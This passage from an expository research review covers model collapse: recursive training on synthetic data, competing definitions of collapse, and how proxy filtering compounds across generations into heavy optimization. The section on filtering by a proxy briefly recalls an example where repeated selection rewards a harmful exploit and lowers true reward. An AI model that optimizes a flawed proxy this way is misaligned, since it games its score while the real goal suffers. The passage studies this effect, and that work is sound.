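With 10% real data, a coarse feature with r = 0.99 ends at 91% of its original strength, and a fine one with r = 0.9 ends at 47%. Khelifa and colleagues prove that stopping later in each successive generation can eliminate the build-up.

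A stable average can hide such losses. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator for six rounds on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the outputs as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise in the recycled images had made typical bags less typical and caused the classifier to label other items as bags.

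Synthetic data aren't harmful in themselves. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In the paper's theory, a model trained entirely on another model's outputs doesn't collapse if that other model gets its information only from stable sources.

### What counts as collapse

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition of collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some define collapse as any rise in error compared with training on real data, while others require the rise to be catastrophic or without limit. Others define it as vanishing variance, lost or blurred categories, lost rare cases, or outputs unlike anything in the real data. The remaining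 definition concerns scaling, or how much a model improves with more data.

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. In one experiment with generated faces, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because error had risen, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because error had stopped rising. The results for the language models in Shumailov's experiment could be disputed in the same way. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the models' perplexity rose, then fell back and settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

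Even the simple chain of normal distributions can count as collapsing or not, depending on how the variance is estimated. Shumailov and colleagues prove that its expected squared distance from the original data grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the wandering mean causes this growth, not the loss of rare values. The proof uses the corrected variance estimate, which divides by 99 for a sample of 100. The maximum-likelihood estimate divides by 100, which makes the variance shrink fast enough that the mean's expected squared drift never exceeds the original variance. The error then stays finite, so the chain doesn't collapse under the "without limit" definition, although both versions lose all their variety.

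The scaling definition is the easiest to satisfy. If a fixed share of the training data comes from a slightly inaccurate model, collecting more of the same mixture removes random error but not the inaccuracy. Performance then levels off, whereas real data would have kept improving it. This can happen even if no model in the series is worse than the one before. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which as little as 1% synthetic data caused collapse and larger models or datasets didn't reliably prevent it.

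Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error for models trained on web-scale data, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. They expect models to lose some rare cases and categories, and are unsure how scaling will be affected. This seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, though Schaeffer and Kazdan also worked on the studies that favour accumulation. Their argument about time is weaker. They estimate that total collapse would take trillions of generations, because the time grows with the size of the dataset, but a word that appears only once is likely to vanish within a few generations.

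### When a proxy filters the outputs

When each model is trained on the previous model's unfiltered outputs, nothing is being maximized, and the losses are like genetic drift, in which a small population can lose a harmless gene by chance. If developers score the outputs and train the next model on the best ones, the score is a proxy, and each generation selects for it again.

The repetition has a simple mathematical form if samples are plentiful, each model reproduces its training data perfectly and the proxy U stays the same. Suppose the filter keeps each response with a probability proportional to e^(λU). After t generations, a response y has probability proportional to

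π_ref(y) · e^(tλU(y)).

This is the tilted policy from earlier with strength tλ, so the number of generations measures the amount of optimization. In the earlier example with a harmful exploit, the first generation of filtering with λ = 1 raises average true reward, the second cancels the gain, and the third lowers it to well below its starting value.

If each generation trains on the best of n responses, the selection compounds, and t generations are equivalent to best-of-nᵗ from the original model. Eight rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-65,536, slightly more selection than in Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n experiment. A developer could therefore end up far past the peak in real performance even if each round seemed mild.

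Many experiments on copying also filter the outputs implicitly. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so the model's own probability acts as the proxy. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues point out that such methods would over-represent common outputs even if the model were perfect.

Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect. A temperature of 0.3 raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.3, so a token twice as likely as another becomes ten times as likely after one generation and about 2,200 times as likely after two. In Gerstgrasser's experiments with replaced data, error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

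Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tried to counteract this bias by training models to ignore tokens they already predict very confidently. They report that models could then tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. This suggests that much of the damage in such experiments comes from favouring likely text, not just from finite samples.

### Selection can undo the protection of old data

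*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies organizations, such as hospitals, that can't pool their records. Each hospital checks synthetic data against its own patients, who may differ from patients elsewhere. The filter then keeps examples that resemble those patients and discards valid examples that don't.

In one mathematical model, the data are normally distributed and the filter keeps the fraction of samples closest to a preferred target. The average then provably moves to this target and the variance goes to zero, even if all earlier data stay in the training set.

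For example, suppose the target is the true average and the filter keeps the half of the samples closest to it. The kept samples have 14% of the original variance. If each generation adds a batch like this to the pool, the pool's variance falls to about 14% of its initial value after 10 generations and about 2% after 100. Without the filter, it would settle at about 98% with 100 samples per generation. The first batch of real data stays in the pool, but after 100 generations it makes up only 1% of the total.

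This decline follows a power law in the number of generations, so it slows but doesn't stop. A stricter filter speeds it up. Qiao and colleagues note that the same mathematics covers best-of-n selection for human preferences. However, the result assumes that the score has a single peak, rather than rating many different outputs equally highly.

As a remedy, they combine summaries of several organizations' data into a shared reference without exchanging the records themselves. Filtering against this broader reference reduced the loss of variety in their experiments.

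The score can also get worse as the chain continues. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) considers a filter that selects variables instead of examples, ranking them by how well they predict labels produced by a previous model. As the labels drift, the filter starts to discard relevant variables, and refitting the final model on the remaining ones can't make up for their loss. Keeping old data helps only if the filter still ranks the relevant variables above the others when it uses the pooled labels.

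### When filtering makes a model better

Repeated training on filtered outputs can keep improving a model if the filter contains information that the model lacks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that checks by an outside verifier, either a human or a better model, prevent collapse and can improve the model. Reinforcement learning with an accurate answer checker works similarly.

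An imperfect verifier can still improve a model, and the model's starting point can determine whether performance then levels off or declines. Suppose the true average of some quantity is 0 and the verifier's target is 0.3. If the model starts with an average of 1, selection moves it toward the target, and its error falls from 1 to 0.3 and levels off. If the model starts at −1, it passes through the true value on its way to 0.3, so its error falls to zero and then rises to 0.3, which is still lower than at the start.

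Even a perfect verifier can't restore a method that has disappeared from the outputs, so developers have to keep old examples, add new ones or reward differences between answers if they want to preserve variety.

### From a chain of models to a single one

Model collapse can't explain why best-of-n gets worse with more samples, because best-of-n doesn't train a model on the outputs. Training on unfiltered outputs doesn't optimize a proxy score, so it can't explain the gold-reward curves for reinforcement learning either.

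Filtered self-training is closer to reinforcement learning, which also samples outputs, scores them and updates the model many times. The mathematics of repeated filtering shows how small selection steps add up, but it assumes a flawed proxy, so it isn't separate evidence that a particular model's performance will fall. To isolate the proxy's effect, researchers could run two otherwise identical training chains and keep the same number of outputs in each, choosing them by proxy score in one and at random in the other.

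The numbers from collapse experiments don't apply to a single heavily optimized model. Most of the language models tested had at most 125 million parameters, and the experiments usually measured prediction error or variety instead of success at a task. We can't infer from higher perplexity on Wikipedia text whether a model can still solve a problem given several attempts.

The experiments also differ in whether a model could retain an ability that no longer appeared in its outputs. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned from a large body of text, so the ability might have survived in the weights. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each generation from scratch, so a model couldn't have kept anything its training data lacked.

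If a model can do something only rarely, a successor trained on its outputs can lose the ability entirely. Suppose heavy optimization leaves a model able to solve a certain kind of problem in only 2% of attempts. It would still usually solve such a problem at least once in 100 attempts. But if a developer draws four responses to each problem and trains a new model on the best one, the training data will contain no correct solution for about 92% of these problems.
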